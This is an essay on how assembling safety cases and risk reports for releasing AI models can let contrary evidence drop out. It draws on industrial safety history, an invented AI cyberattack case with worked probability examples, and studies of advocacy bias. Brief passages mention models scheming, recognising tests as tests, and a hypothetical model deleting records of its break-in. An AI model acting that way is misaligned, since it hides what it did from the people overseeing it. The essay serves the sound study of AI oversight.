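# How assembling an argument for deployment can suppress dissenting evidence

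## What is an argument for deployment, and who writes it?

An argument for deployment is the reasoning and evidence an organisation offers to show that a system is safe enough to release or use. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written such arguments for decades, usually because a regulator would not license them otherwise. Developers of AI models now write them too, mostly under their own policies. The writers know from the start that the argument has to conclude that the system is safe enough. Safety engineers have long disagreed about how this affects the treatment of contrary evidence, such as an odd test result or a lone tester's view that the system is not ready.

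### Safety cases

The most developed form of argument for deployment is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a given context. "Safe enough" is a claim about outcomes, so a list of tests and standards is not a safety case without an explanation of why the results make the risk acceptable. The claim is limited to the given context, so a case for a model that runs behind filters on a company's website does not cover the same model with the filters off. The author bears the burden of proof, because the system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing.

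Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which began writing safety cases for its designs after the 1957 Windscale reactor accident. A 1965 law made them compulsory. Other industries kept to prescriptive rules for longer. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and British regulators drafted rules that would have required hazardous sites to produce something close to a safety case. Before those rules took effect, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin, and the European Community issued a directive along similar lines.

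The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later than some other industries. It was still using an older permit system in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster recommended that the industry use safety cases too. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but other things also changed after the disaster, so it's unclear how much of the drop was due to safety cases.

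New British systems in defence, nuclear power and rail now need a safety case before they can enter service, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) note in *Safety Cases*. (The Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, had one.)

Early safety cases were prose narratives about a design. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor whose emergency shutdown relied on computers, and engineers found they had no good way to fit a computer into the narrative. By Rushby's account, they solved this by requiring an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals. During the 1990s, that argument took the tree shape it has today. A top claim states the property the author wants to establish. An argument step justifies it from lower claims, further steps justify those, and the lowest claims rest directly on evidence such as test results, measurements,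 and inspections.

Such a tree is never a proof, because nobody can test every path through a program of even moderate size. Rushby would confine the remaining doubt to the bottom of the tree by making the upper steps strictly logical, so that the top claim must be true if the lower claims are. Reviewers can then concentrate on judging whether the evidence is good enough.

### An invented example

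Suppose a company wants to offer a new AI model to the public, and the concern is cyberattacks. The top claim of its argument might be that offering the model through its website does not create an unacceptable risk of a serious cyberattack. Four other claims support this one.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Breaking into a company network is the only route to serious harm that the model could open up | A survey of attack routes by security specialists |
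| 2. The model cannot break into such a network in testing | Results from 40 simulated networks |
| 3. The tests drew out the most that the model can do | A log of the tools, prompts and repeat attempts that testers gave it |
| 4. Nothing that users add later will lift the model above its tested level before the next assessment | A forecast of gains from better tools and prompts |

The top claim follows if all four hold, and loses its support if any one fails. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it could not do serious harm even if it tried. Their own sketch defines "unacceptable" as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

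In this example, the model made no progress on 39 of the simulated networks but broke into one. This is an anomalous finding, a result that does not fit the conclusion the other evidence supports. One of the six testers also thinks that two weeks of testing was too short to establish claim 3. This is a minority concern, a doubt about safety held by few of the people involved in a decision. Each bears on a particular claim in the table, so the author has an obvious place to put it.

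Real documents follow the same plan but are much longer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its *Risk Report* in August 2026. The section on misalignment (roughly, models acting on aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. Claim 7, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, corresponds to the first row above. A section on limitations lists four ways the assessment could be wrong, one being that models may recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes.

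### System cards, risk reports and other names

AI companies do this work in documents with several different names. One is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe the tests it ran and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, covers weapons, hacking, child safety and much else, and some of its findings are unflattering. For example, in tests of security tasks without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The card states that the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low and refers to the August risk report for the reasoning.

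In a risk report, an AI company states how large it thinks the risks from its models are, and why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months. Each report covers every public model and some internal ones, and must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. Anthropic has used other names for similar documents. Its policy once called for an "affirmative case" on misalignment when models passed a certain capability threshold, and in February 2026 the company published a "sabotage risk report" for Claude Opus 4.6 because it was finding it hard to rule out with confidence that the threshold had been passed.

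The Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, a company-wide plan for assessing and reducing risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks. A framework is not yet an argument for deployment, because a developer can follow all its own rules and still need to explain why following them keeps the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues would make that explanation part of the safety case.

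### Who tests, writes, reviews and decides

In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, the operator makes the argument and a regulator has to approve it before granting a licence. With AI models, the developer usually tests the model, writes the argument, reviews it and decides whether to release the model.

Much of the contrary evidence comes from red teams, people assigned to find ways a system fails or can be misused. They may be employees, like Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, which tests the limits of models' abilities, or outsiders working for a reward. Software can also do some of this work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system in October 2026 that tries to get past its filters on chemical and biological weapons. The company's goal was for the system to do this at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined.

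Anthropic's policy, in the version effective from July 2026, describes the later steps fairly exactly. The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what the company will do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the point that other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway. The colleagues' comments go with the report to the executives and then to the board and the Trust, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. A doubt that the drafters left out could therefore still reach the people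 who decide, provided somebody wrote it down.

Outsiders increasingly take part in the review. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with two reviews, one by two named colleagues and the other by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR also reviewed part of the August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal text, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

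In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In the next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but it disagreed with Anthropic in finding it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such reviewers can publish an objection, but they do not decide whether a model is released. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when either a report covers models above a high capability threshold and its public version omits information an outside researcher would need, or the Trust asks for one.

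### What counts as suppression

The final document on the model that broke into one network out of 40 might state that the model failed on all 39 properly configured networks and leave out the other one. This omission could happen in quite different ways.

The author may have fallen into confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or is trying to show. In that case, the author expected the model to fail, so they searched its one success for a flaw in the set-up, found a weak password, and discarded the result. Nobody searched the 39 failures for flaws that might have held the model back. The author would sincerely believe everything in the document. Alternatively, the author may have thought the break-in was genuine and deliberately concealed it because it would delay the launch.

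An author who honestly rejects a weak objection still includes it in the argument. The author has the testers fix the password and run the model 20 more times, and it doesn't break in again. The author then reports the break-in, the fix, the new runs and the reason for standing by claim 2, so an executive who reads the argument can still disagree.

From here on, suppression means that contrary evidence fails to reach the decision-maker, or fails to count, without having been answered. The biased author and the concealing author both suppressed the break-in, but the author who reran the test did not. Evidence also fails to count when it appears, say in an appendix, but nobody has adjusted a claim because of it or explained why no claim needed adjusting.

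The definition leaves out motive because an executive who never hears of the fortieth network is equally misinformed whether the author lied or was too easily satisfied. Motive is also hard to establish from outside, whereas an investigator with the test records can check whether a finding reached the document and whether anyone dealt with it. The remedies differ too, since the threat of punishment may deter a liar but does little to correct an author who sincerely thinks the result was a glitch. Not every overruled dissenter has been suppressed, because the author may have answered the objection. The hard cases will be about what qualifies as an answer. For example, "the network was misconfigured" qualifies if somebody checked the configuration.

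### The dispute over writing the argument down

Defenders of safety cases think that writing the argument down makes dissenting evidence harder to suppress. Buhl and colleagues maintain that an explicit argument makes flaws in the reasoning and gaps in the evidence easier to spot, and helps people who disagree find out where they disagree. The doubtful tester in the example can now question claim 3 instead of saying that the model feels unready, and others can check the testing log to see whether the doubt is justified. Rushby adds that standards that merely list the evidence to collect also depend on an argument, but nobody can inspect it because nobody wrote it out.

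Critics reply that an author who starts from the conclusion will go looking for support. Habli and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who suggested in 2011 that safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost. Habli and colleagues work on safety cases themselves and think some of the criticisms rest on false premises, but they find the concern about confirmation bias credible. Rushby, who broadly supports safety cases, worries that a custom-made case may have too few readers beyond its developers and the regulator to overcome the bias. He recommends that several reviewers with different points of view search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument or a piece of evidence.

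The objection has also been raised about AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report the view of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Their own complaint is that AI safety cases mostly justify a model that already exists, whereas in aerospace the safety case begins with the design and grows with it. Starting late risks what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. That worry seems fair, because rewording the document is much easier than changing a finished model.

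Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety. The main study of their effectiveness drew on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. This lack of research is not evidence for or against safety cases.

The two sides may be talking about different gaps. A tree of claims shows when a claim has no support, but not when a test result has been left out. A careful reader of the invented safety case would notice if claim 3 had no evidence, but could not tell from "all 39 properly configured networks" that the model had got into a fortieth. So it matters how often contrary evidence is lost before it reaches the tree, and whether anyone besides the author can see this happen.

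## How can evidence against release drop out along the way?

In the invented safety case, a new AI model broke into one of 40 simulated company networks. Before an executive can weigh that result, it has to get through a test plan, a tester's log, perhaps a rerun, a summary, the tree of claims and a page or two at the front of the document. It can drop out at any of these points without anyone lying.

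### From the test plan to the log

The break-in became evidence only because someone had put that network in the test set. If the planner had picked 40 networks with up-to-date software, the tests might not have produced a single break-in. Evidence lost at this point is the hardest to notice afterwards, because there is no record of a test that nobody ran.

Leveson's lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, describe a case in which analysts who were not advocates of a new missile defence system looked for ways it could launch by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended, and standard techniques could not have found them.

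A reassuring test result can also be applied to models that nobody tested. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. If a model stays below one, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outsiders, points out that relying on old results this way is difficult because some of these capabilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make it a better product, so the developer is working to increase them.

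After a test has run, someone has to decide what counts as a finding. Suppose a test gives the model an hour to reach a certain file. A model that needs 65 minutes gets the same score as one that never got past the login page. The tester may mention the near miss in the log, but the results table records only successes. Behaviour that the test wasn't designed to measure is even easier to lose. Suppose the model breaks into a network and then deletes the records of its visit. The deletion is arguably more worrying than the break-in, but the results form has no place to record it.

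The break-in itself does count, so the team checks the set-up and runs the test again. It doesn't check the 39 clean results this way, though a crashed tool or a badly written prompt may explain some of them. Because the team corrects false alarms but not false reassurances, the overall result shifts towards "safe" even if every correction was right.

### From the log to the executive summary

The tester's log of the break-in might run to several pages. The results section reports it as "1 of 40", a draft summary as "a 2.5% success rate", and the executive reads that the model "rarely succeeded". Each version is true, but claim 2 in the safety case was that the model *cannot* break into such a network, and one success is much stronger evidence against that claim than an average of 2.5% suggests.

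Published reports on AI models can also summarize results poorly. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests on chemical and biological risks, some reports describe a model as scoring "above human average" without clearly defining those humans' expertise. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) adds that poor summaries may be deliberate, because developers have an incentive to look good and may choose what to disclose accordingly.

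The author must then find a place for the finding in the argument. The break-in fits because it contradicts claim 2, but the deleted records don't fit anywhere, because all four claims concern what the model could do to a network and not whether it hides what it has done. The author can add a fifth claim, which will need its own evidence, or decide that the deletion is off topic. Real documents have similar gaps. DeepMind's framework covers misuse, AI research and misalignment, and the external reviewers noted that a combination of misuse and misalignment falls outside all of these categories. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, found that the 104-page report omitted whole categories of risk and proposed adding a section called "Risks Not Considered".

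Doubts about method are easier to drop than bad results. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes a rebuttal, which is evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which is a reason to think that the support for the claim is weak. The break-in is a rebuttal. The tester who thinks two weeks of testing was too short is undercutting claim 3, that the tests drew out the most the model can do. An author has to remove a number to leave out the break-in, but can leave out the tester's doubt without removing any numbers.

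Finally, few executives read the whole argument. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the SCSC, a British professional network for safety engineers, explains that a full case can be so long that authors commonly put a short report on top of it. Under the guidance, the case should communicate known deficiencies. But the short report is mostly about the top claim, while objections tend to attach to claims several levels down. An author can therefore record an objection in the full case and still leave the executive unaware of it.

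Deadlines make each of these losses more likely, because an anomaly adds work to a task that a clean result would have finished. Investigating the break-in properly could take a week, whereas writing "weak password" takes a minute. Hawkins argues that engineers who start the safety case only after the system is complete come under more pressure to "show the system is safe", which makes confirmation bias more likely. This is a judgement about engineering practice, and measurements of how much deadlines matter would be useful.

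### Three concerns in ten tests

A simple example shows how badly an incomplete report can mislead. Suppose that before any testing, a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The developer runs ten independent tests, each of which raises a concern with probability 0.4 if the model is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe. Three of the ten raise a concern.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each concern multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each clean result multiplies them by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. A reader who sees all ten results should therefore reach

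(1/9) × 4³ × (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.42,

which is a probability of about 29%.

Now suppose the report contains only the seven clean results, and the reader assumes there were no others. The factor of 4³ disappears and the odds fall to about 0.0065, a probability of about 0.6%. The omission makes the risk look about 45 times smaller, although the report contains no false sentences.

A reader who knows that the developer ran ten tests can recover the 29% if they also realise why three are missing. If the author left out those three because they raised concerns, their absence is as informative as the results would have been. If the testers lost them in a power cut, the reader has no reason to move from 0.6%. So a report needs to give both the number of tests and the reason for any gap. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks for roughly this. It includes questions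 about unreported tests on earlier versions of a model and about "file-drawer" risks, meaning results that stay unpublished. It also mentions cryptographic commitments, which could let a developer fix a private test plan in advance and later prove that it hadn't changed.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that retesting is one-sided. The team reruns every test that raises a concern, records the concern only if it comes up again, and never reruns a clean test. If the reruns are independent, an unsafe model gets a recorded concern on each test with probability 0.4² = 0.16, and a safe one with probability 0.1² = 0.01. If all ten tests end up clean, a reader who thinks each test ran once will put the risk at 0.2%, but the correct figure is 2.1%. The retesting rule isn't wrong in itself, and it makes a recorded concern much stronger evidence. But it also makes a clean result weaker evidence, and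 the reader can't allow for that without knowing the rule.

Real tests rarely come with known error rates. DeepMind's external reviewers tried a related exercise, asking how strongly each test result favoured the claim it was meant to support. The two people who did it found that it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but they could not use the outputs directly. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* applies this kind of arithmetic to a whole body of evidence about scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims of its own. In its example, very favourable evidence brings the probability of scheming down to 3%, and the developer would still need further evidence favouring safety by 13 to 1 to get it down to 0.25%. Such calculations are more useful for seeing which omissions matter a lot than for their exact figures, which deserve little trust.

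### Explaining anomalies away one at a time

Evidence can also fail to count even when the report includes every result. With the same 10% prior, a single concern that is four times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe raises the odds that it is unsafe from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of about 31%. The author finds a plausible innocent explanation and writes that the concern is probably harmless. This is reasonable, since there is a 69% chance that the model is safe.

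A week later another concern of the same strength comes up, and then a third. If the author goes back to 10% each time, each concern raises the probability that the model is unsafe to only 31%, and the author writes "probably harmless" all three times. But the concerns should accumulate. After the first, the author should start from 31%, so the second raises the probability to 64% and the third to 88%.

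The ten-test example included these same three concerns, but the answer there was only 29% because the seven clean results lowered it from 88%. A critic who quotes the three concerns and leaves out the clean tests would therefore also mislead readers, in the other direction.

The 88% is correct only if the concerns are independent, meaning that once you know whether the model is safe, seeing one concern doesn't change the chance of seeing another. If they instead share a cause, such as a misconfigured logging tool that would have produced all three or none, they are no more evidence than a single concern, and the probability stays at 31%. Partial overlap gives a probability in between. For example, if the second and third concerns are each only twice as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one once the first has occurred, the probability is 64%.

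An author who finds a common cause for the concerns has a legitimate reason to discount them, as long as somebody checks that explanation. In this case, that means repairing the logging tool and running the tests again. Three unrelated excuses are much less convincing, because all of them have to be true.

Clean results can also share a cause. If a single poor prompt would have made all seven clean tests come out clean, they should count as one test, and the answer to the ten-test example rises from 29% to 83%. A team hoping to release the model has much less reason to look for that prompt.

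### Who has to prove what

A safety case is supposed to put the burden of proof on its author. According to the podcast The Safety of Work, this arrangement arose because major accidents had shown how little knowledge and access regulators had.

That burden can move back in the course of one meeting. The doubtful tester says that two weeks was too short. A manager asks for evidence that the model would do better with four weeks. The only way to get it is to test for another two weeks, which nobody has approved, so the doubt lapses for want of evidence. But claim 3 was the author's to prove, and the tester has ended up having to disprove it. (Engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger described a similar reversal.)

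The reversal can change the decision without changing any of the evidence. In the ten-test example, the chance that the model is unsafe is 29%. A company that releases a model only if this chance is below 5% would hold it back, but a company that holds a model back only when someone has shown that it is more likely unsafe than safe would release it. The second company would also release after any single concern, where the chance is 31%. The right threshold depends partly on how much harm false alarms do, but whoever sets it should know whether they are asking for evidence that the model is safe or evidence that it is unsafe.

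In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes that AI companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases, and considers this problem as an objection. Evidence about advanced AI will probably be sparse, and companies can hide damaging evidence or avoid looking for it. So it matters a lot whether the public conclusion is that a company "can't argue for safety", which sounds like a reason to pause, or that there is "no compelling evidence for risks", which sounds like permission to release. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing out their flaws would be enough to stop a release.

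Early in a project, authors often write down claims that they intend to support later. The SCSC guidance warns that without enough critical review these claims can become self-fulfilling prophecies, and recommends that assurance work include a search for counter-evidence. Without these checks, a claim that began as a plan can stay in the argument simply because nobody has disproved it.

### Leveson's critique and the replies

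In her lecture slides, Leveson argues that the problem starts with the kind of document engineers are writing. She says that people can always argue that a system is safe and produce evidence for it, whether or not it is safe, and that they focus on evidence that confirms their goal and interpret it to fit. She reasons that engineers who set out to prove a system safe will therefore collect the evidence that it is. She concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety.

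Leveson's preferred alternative is something like MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that sets out safety tasks for developers, including hazard analysis. On an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) wrote that a developer following a required process does not choose what to tell the regulator and does not get to ignore negative evidence.

Greenblatt makes a similar criticism of AI companies. Writing a safety case puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe", and Greenblatt thinks the effect is worse when the company would probably go ahead even without a good case. A risk report could instead set out the strongest arguments on both sides. A reader of the Redwood Research blog replied that calling the document a risk report would hardly change what people write. Greenblatt concedes that the pressure to play down concerns would remain.

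One reply to Leveson is that every method of showing safety has this weakness. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, argued in the same 2014 thread that under any form of regulation, developers can be selective about the facts they present to a regulator. The problem may also extend beyond regulation. Reiman and Rollenhagen, writing about safety management in general, observe that people's expectations guide their search for evidence and lead them to neglect contradictory information.

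Leveson's answer to Chambers seems about half right. A compulsory list of tasks stops an author from skipping an inconvenient analysis, so it protects evidence at the start of the path from test to decision. But someone still has to judge whether the break-in was a fluke and decide how to describe it to an executive.

Peter Wilkinson, who spent a decade regulating offshore oil and gas in Britain, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that prescriptive rules also rest on an unproven assumption, that whoever follows them will be safe. He accepts that confirmation bias matters and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously. This is a good answer for oil platforms but a weaker one for AI models, because their developer usually reviews its own argument and decides on the release itself.

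Peter Ladkin, a professor who works closely with safety assessors, doubts that the effect exists. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (Ladkin, 2014), from another thread on the same list, notes that some companies present the same material for the same equipment whether or not the rules call for a safety case. Ladkin reports seeing no systematic bias in how assessors approach it. But assessors see only what has reached the document, so his observation is little evidence about whether findings were lost earlier. Reviewers can also miss gaps. Leveson described an air traffic control standard in which her own project easily found important missing cases, even though a very long list of experts had vetted it.

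Other defenders accept that the bias exists but blame bad practice. Hawkins argues that writing down a top claim should start an inquiry into whether it holds, and that engineers should look for ways the system may be unsafe as they build the argument. Tracy White gave the example of an emergency door release, which an inquiry into a train accident had recommended fitting. White set out to argue that the device made a passenger train safer, but the evidence pointed the other way, and the case ended up showing that removing or disabling it would lower the overall risk. White (2014) added in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that authors can ignore unfavourable results, but that they can do so under prescriptive rules too, and that it is dishonest in both cases.

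White's story is good evidence that an author who starts from a conclusion can still abandon it. It doesn't show how many authors in the same position kept the claim, and it doesn't cover an author who sincerely believes that the bad result was a glitch. There is some evidence that assembling the argument can uncover risks as well as hide them. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes an expert who was working on how to keep a group of AI models from all being misaligned in the same way, and who said they wouldn't have been thinking about this if they hadn't tried to plan a comprehensive safety case.

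Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, and says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case untainted by confirmation bias. If so, better practice could reduce the bias but not remove it. Leveson's critics could accept that and still ask whether checklists do any better. The safety researcher Andrew Rae summed up the mailing-list dispute and found that the participants agreed on more than they thought, including that safety cases do not replace competent review. He identified one scientific disagreement, over whether making the safety argument explicit increases confirmation bias.

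## Does arguing for one side change how people read evidence?

An experiment could test whether writing a safety argument makes its author more biased, but most of the relevant experiments are about lawsuits and police files. These are still informative because a lawyer preparing for trial, like the author of a safety case, knows the conclusion before opening the file. Researchers can also give two people the same file and opposite conclusions to defend, which hardly ever happens with a real system.

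### Learning your side before or after reading

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), participants negotiated a mock lawsuit for $100,000 over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Some learned whether they would be the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the case file. The others found out after reading it, just before the negotiation. Everyone also predicted what a judge who had read the file would award.

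Across this team's experiments, plaintiffs on average predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. Participants who learned their side late showed no such bias and settled more easily, as three of the four researchers reported in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997).

By the time they negotiated, both groups had a side to defend and the same reasons to want to win. They differed only in whether they had known their side while reading, so the bias must have arisen then. Bluffing is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers rewarded accurate predictions of the award. Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed these studies in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) and concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

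Of the experiments on lawsuits, this one is probably the most relevant to safety cases. It suggests that a company could reduce the bias by having engineers read the test logs before anyone tells them what the document has to show. That would be hard to arrange, because the engineers would already know whether the company hopes to release the model. Babcock and colleagues point out a similar problem with real collisions, where people know from the outset whether they are the victim or the culprit.

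### Listing the weaknesses in your own case

The 1997 experiment tested a remedy that works even when people already know their side. In 49 pairs, 98 MBA students negotiated a settlement, and their results counted towards their grades. Each pair read 27 pages of testimony and witness reports and then had 30 minutes to settle, with each side paying $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied. It was $30,560, which nobody knew in advance. Before negotiating, the students in half of the pairs had to write down the weaknesses in their own case.

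| | No list (26 pairs) | List of own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 | 1 |
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Making the lists seems to have removed the plaintiffs' tendency to predict higher awards than the defendants did, but it left a lot of ordinary error in both sides' predictions of what the judge would award. A plaintiff who had made a list was about as likely to predict a lower award than the defendant as a higher one. Going by the reported standard errors, the gaps between the two sides' predictions varied at least as much among pairs who made lists as among pairs who didn't (a standard deviation of about $29,000, against $20,000).

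The instructions also warned people that litigants often overlook their own weaknesses. The warning probably wasn't what helped, because in earlier work the team had only told litigants about the bias, and neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed. Those litigants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants authors to record objections to their own safety cases, but neither the opponent nor the judge saw the lists in the experiment, so writers could be honest without putting themselves at a disadvantage. An author who lists weaknesses in a safety case shows them to the executive who can stop the release, and so has a reason to pick weaknesses that are easy to answer. A private list made before drafting starts would be closer to what Babcock and colleagues tested.

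### How a verdict pulls the evidence into line

People also interpret evidence in a biased way when nobody has assigned them a side. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, act as judges in an invented libel case. Smith, an investor, had posted a pessimistic message about a software company, Quest, on an internet bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disputed six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether Smith was vindictive, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

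Before hearing about the case, the students rated versions of the same arguments in short, unconnected stories. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon left six of the 54 students out of the main analysis because they had changed their minds late. Of the other 48, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Although the case was evidently close, three-quarters of these students rated their confidence at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale.

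On a scale from −5 (for Smith) to 5 (for Quest), the average for students who later supported Quest rose from 0.37 to 1.42, while the average for those who later supported Smith fell from −0.20 to −1.56. The six points and the verdict also became more closely correlated, with 20 of the 21 correlations significantly positive by the end, up from two at the start. Students who had found both the newspaper and the telephone comparisons mildly convincing now liked one and rejected the other.

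Some of the students also gave ratings partway through, while they believed they were waiting to hear another judge's ruling. By then their ratings had already shifted about as much as they would by the end. So the shift seems to be part of how people reach a decision when the evidence conflicts, not just a way of defending a decision they have already made.

In a second experiment, 19 students rated the arguments, gave a verdict a week later, and after another week tried to recall their first ratings. Smith's supporters recalled an average of −1.32, when it had been −0.30. Quest's supporters recalled theirs almost exactly. With so few people, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so it is only a hint. If the difference is real, it is a good reason to keep dated notes, since an author may forget having once found an anomaly worrying.

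Some of this shift may be reasonable. Someone who decides that Smith was vindictive has reason to be more suspicious of the message. But people also changed their views on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, which has nothing to do with Smith's motives. The even split is also hard to reconcile with everyone's confidence, since two groups who had read the same file were equally sure of opposite verdicts.

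Simon and others followed this up in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*. When participants changed their preferred verdict, their evaluation of the facts changed to match. Varying the standard of proof changed how many people chose each verdict, but not the pattern of these shifts. By analogy, a company that demands stronger evidence of safety might release fewer models without making its staff read the evidence any more fairly.

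This is a problem for safety cases because reviewers are supposed to judge each claim in the tree separately. Reviewers who conclude from the break-in on the fortieth network that the model is dangerous may also start to doubt the log of testers' prompts, while those who conclude from the 39 failures that it is safe may find the same log adequate. Four approving ratings would then be much weaker support than four independent ones.

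Small shifts in the same direction add up quickly. In the earlier example of ten tests, the chance that the model was unsafe came to 29%. Suppose the author is slightly generous throughout, and multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 4 for each of the three concerns and by 0.6 instead of 2/3 for each of the seven clean results. The odds become

(1/9) × 3³ × 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.084,

which is a probability of about 8%. A colleague checking any one of those ten judgements would probably let it pass.

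The students in Holyoak and Simon's study had no client and nothing to gain from either verdict. This supports the argument, made in reply to Greenblatt, that calling the document a risk report would change little.

### Advocates who already know the facts

In *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) concluded from ten experiments with 3,104 participants that people cannot control the effect of advocacy on their beliefs. The experiments tested lawyers' common claim that they can argue for a client without coming to believe the argument.

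In the first experiment, participants were told outright that Harrison, a finance executive, was either innocent or guilty of embezzling $1.5 million. Each was then assigned to prosecute or defend him in a computer game, with $10 bonuses for the best players. The advocacy consisted of pressing the space bar quickly to remove the word "guilty" or "innocent" from the screen. Participants also rated how far various good and bad acts reflected Harrison's true self. Defenders rated the good acts 7.2 on average and the bad acts 4.8, while prosecutors rated the good acts 5.9 and the bad acts 6.4.

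In another experiment, about 300 people prepared to campaign for or against a stranger in a small election game. Before the campaign began, they saw the stranger's answers to a quiz, some of which the stranger had dishonestly marked as correct, and could deduct up to five cents for each lie. Although both groups saw the same lies, future supporters deducted about 3.0 cents and future opponents about 4.2.

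The last two experiments each used 200 practising lawyers, who imagined representing either a chemical company or the former employee it was suing over trade secrets. In the second, they could win $200 by correctly guessing whether the former employee had stolen the secrets. The assigned side still affected their view of his character. The effect was smaller than in the first lawyer experiment, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so it's hard to tell whether the prize reduced it.

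These results are strong evidence that being on a side changes some beliefs, even when people have a reason to be accurate. They are weaker evidence about how people read test results, because much of Melnikoff and Strohminger's data concerns character, and deciding that Harrison is decent at heart is very different from deciding that a break-in was a fluke. However, they also found effects on beliefs about guilt and punishment. According to the accompanying *Reporting Summary* (Melnikoff, 2020), they excluded 16% of respondents for failing attention checks, though they had planned these exclusions in advance.

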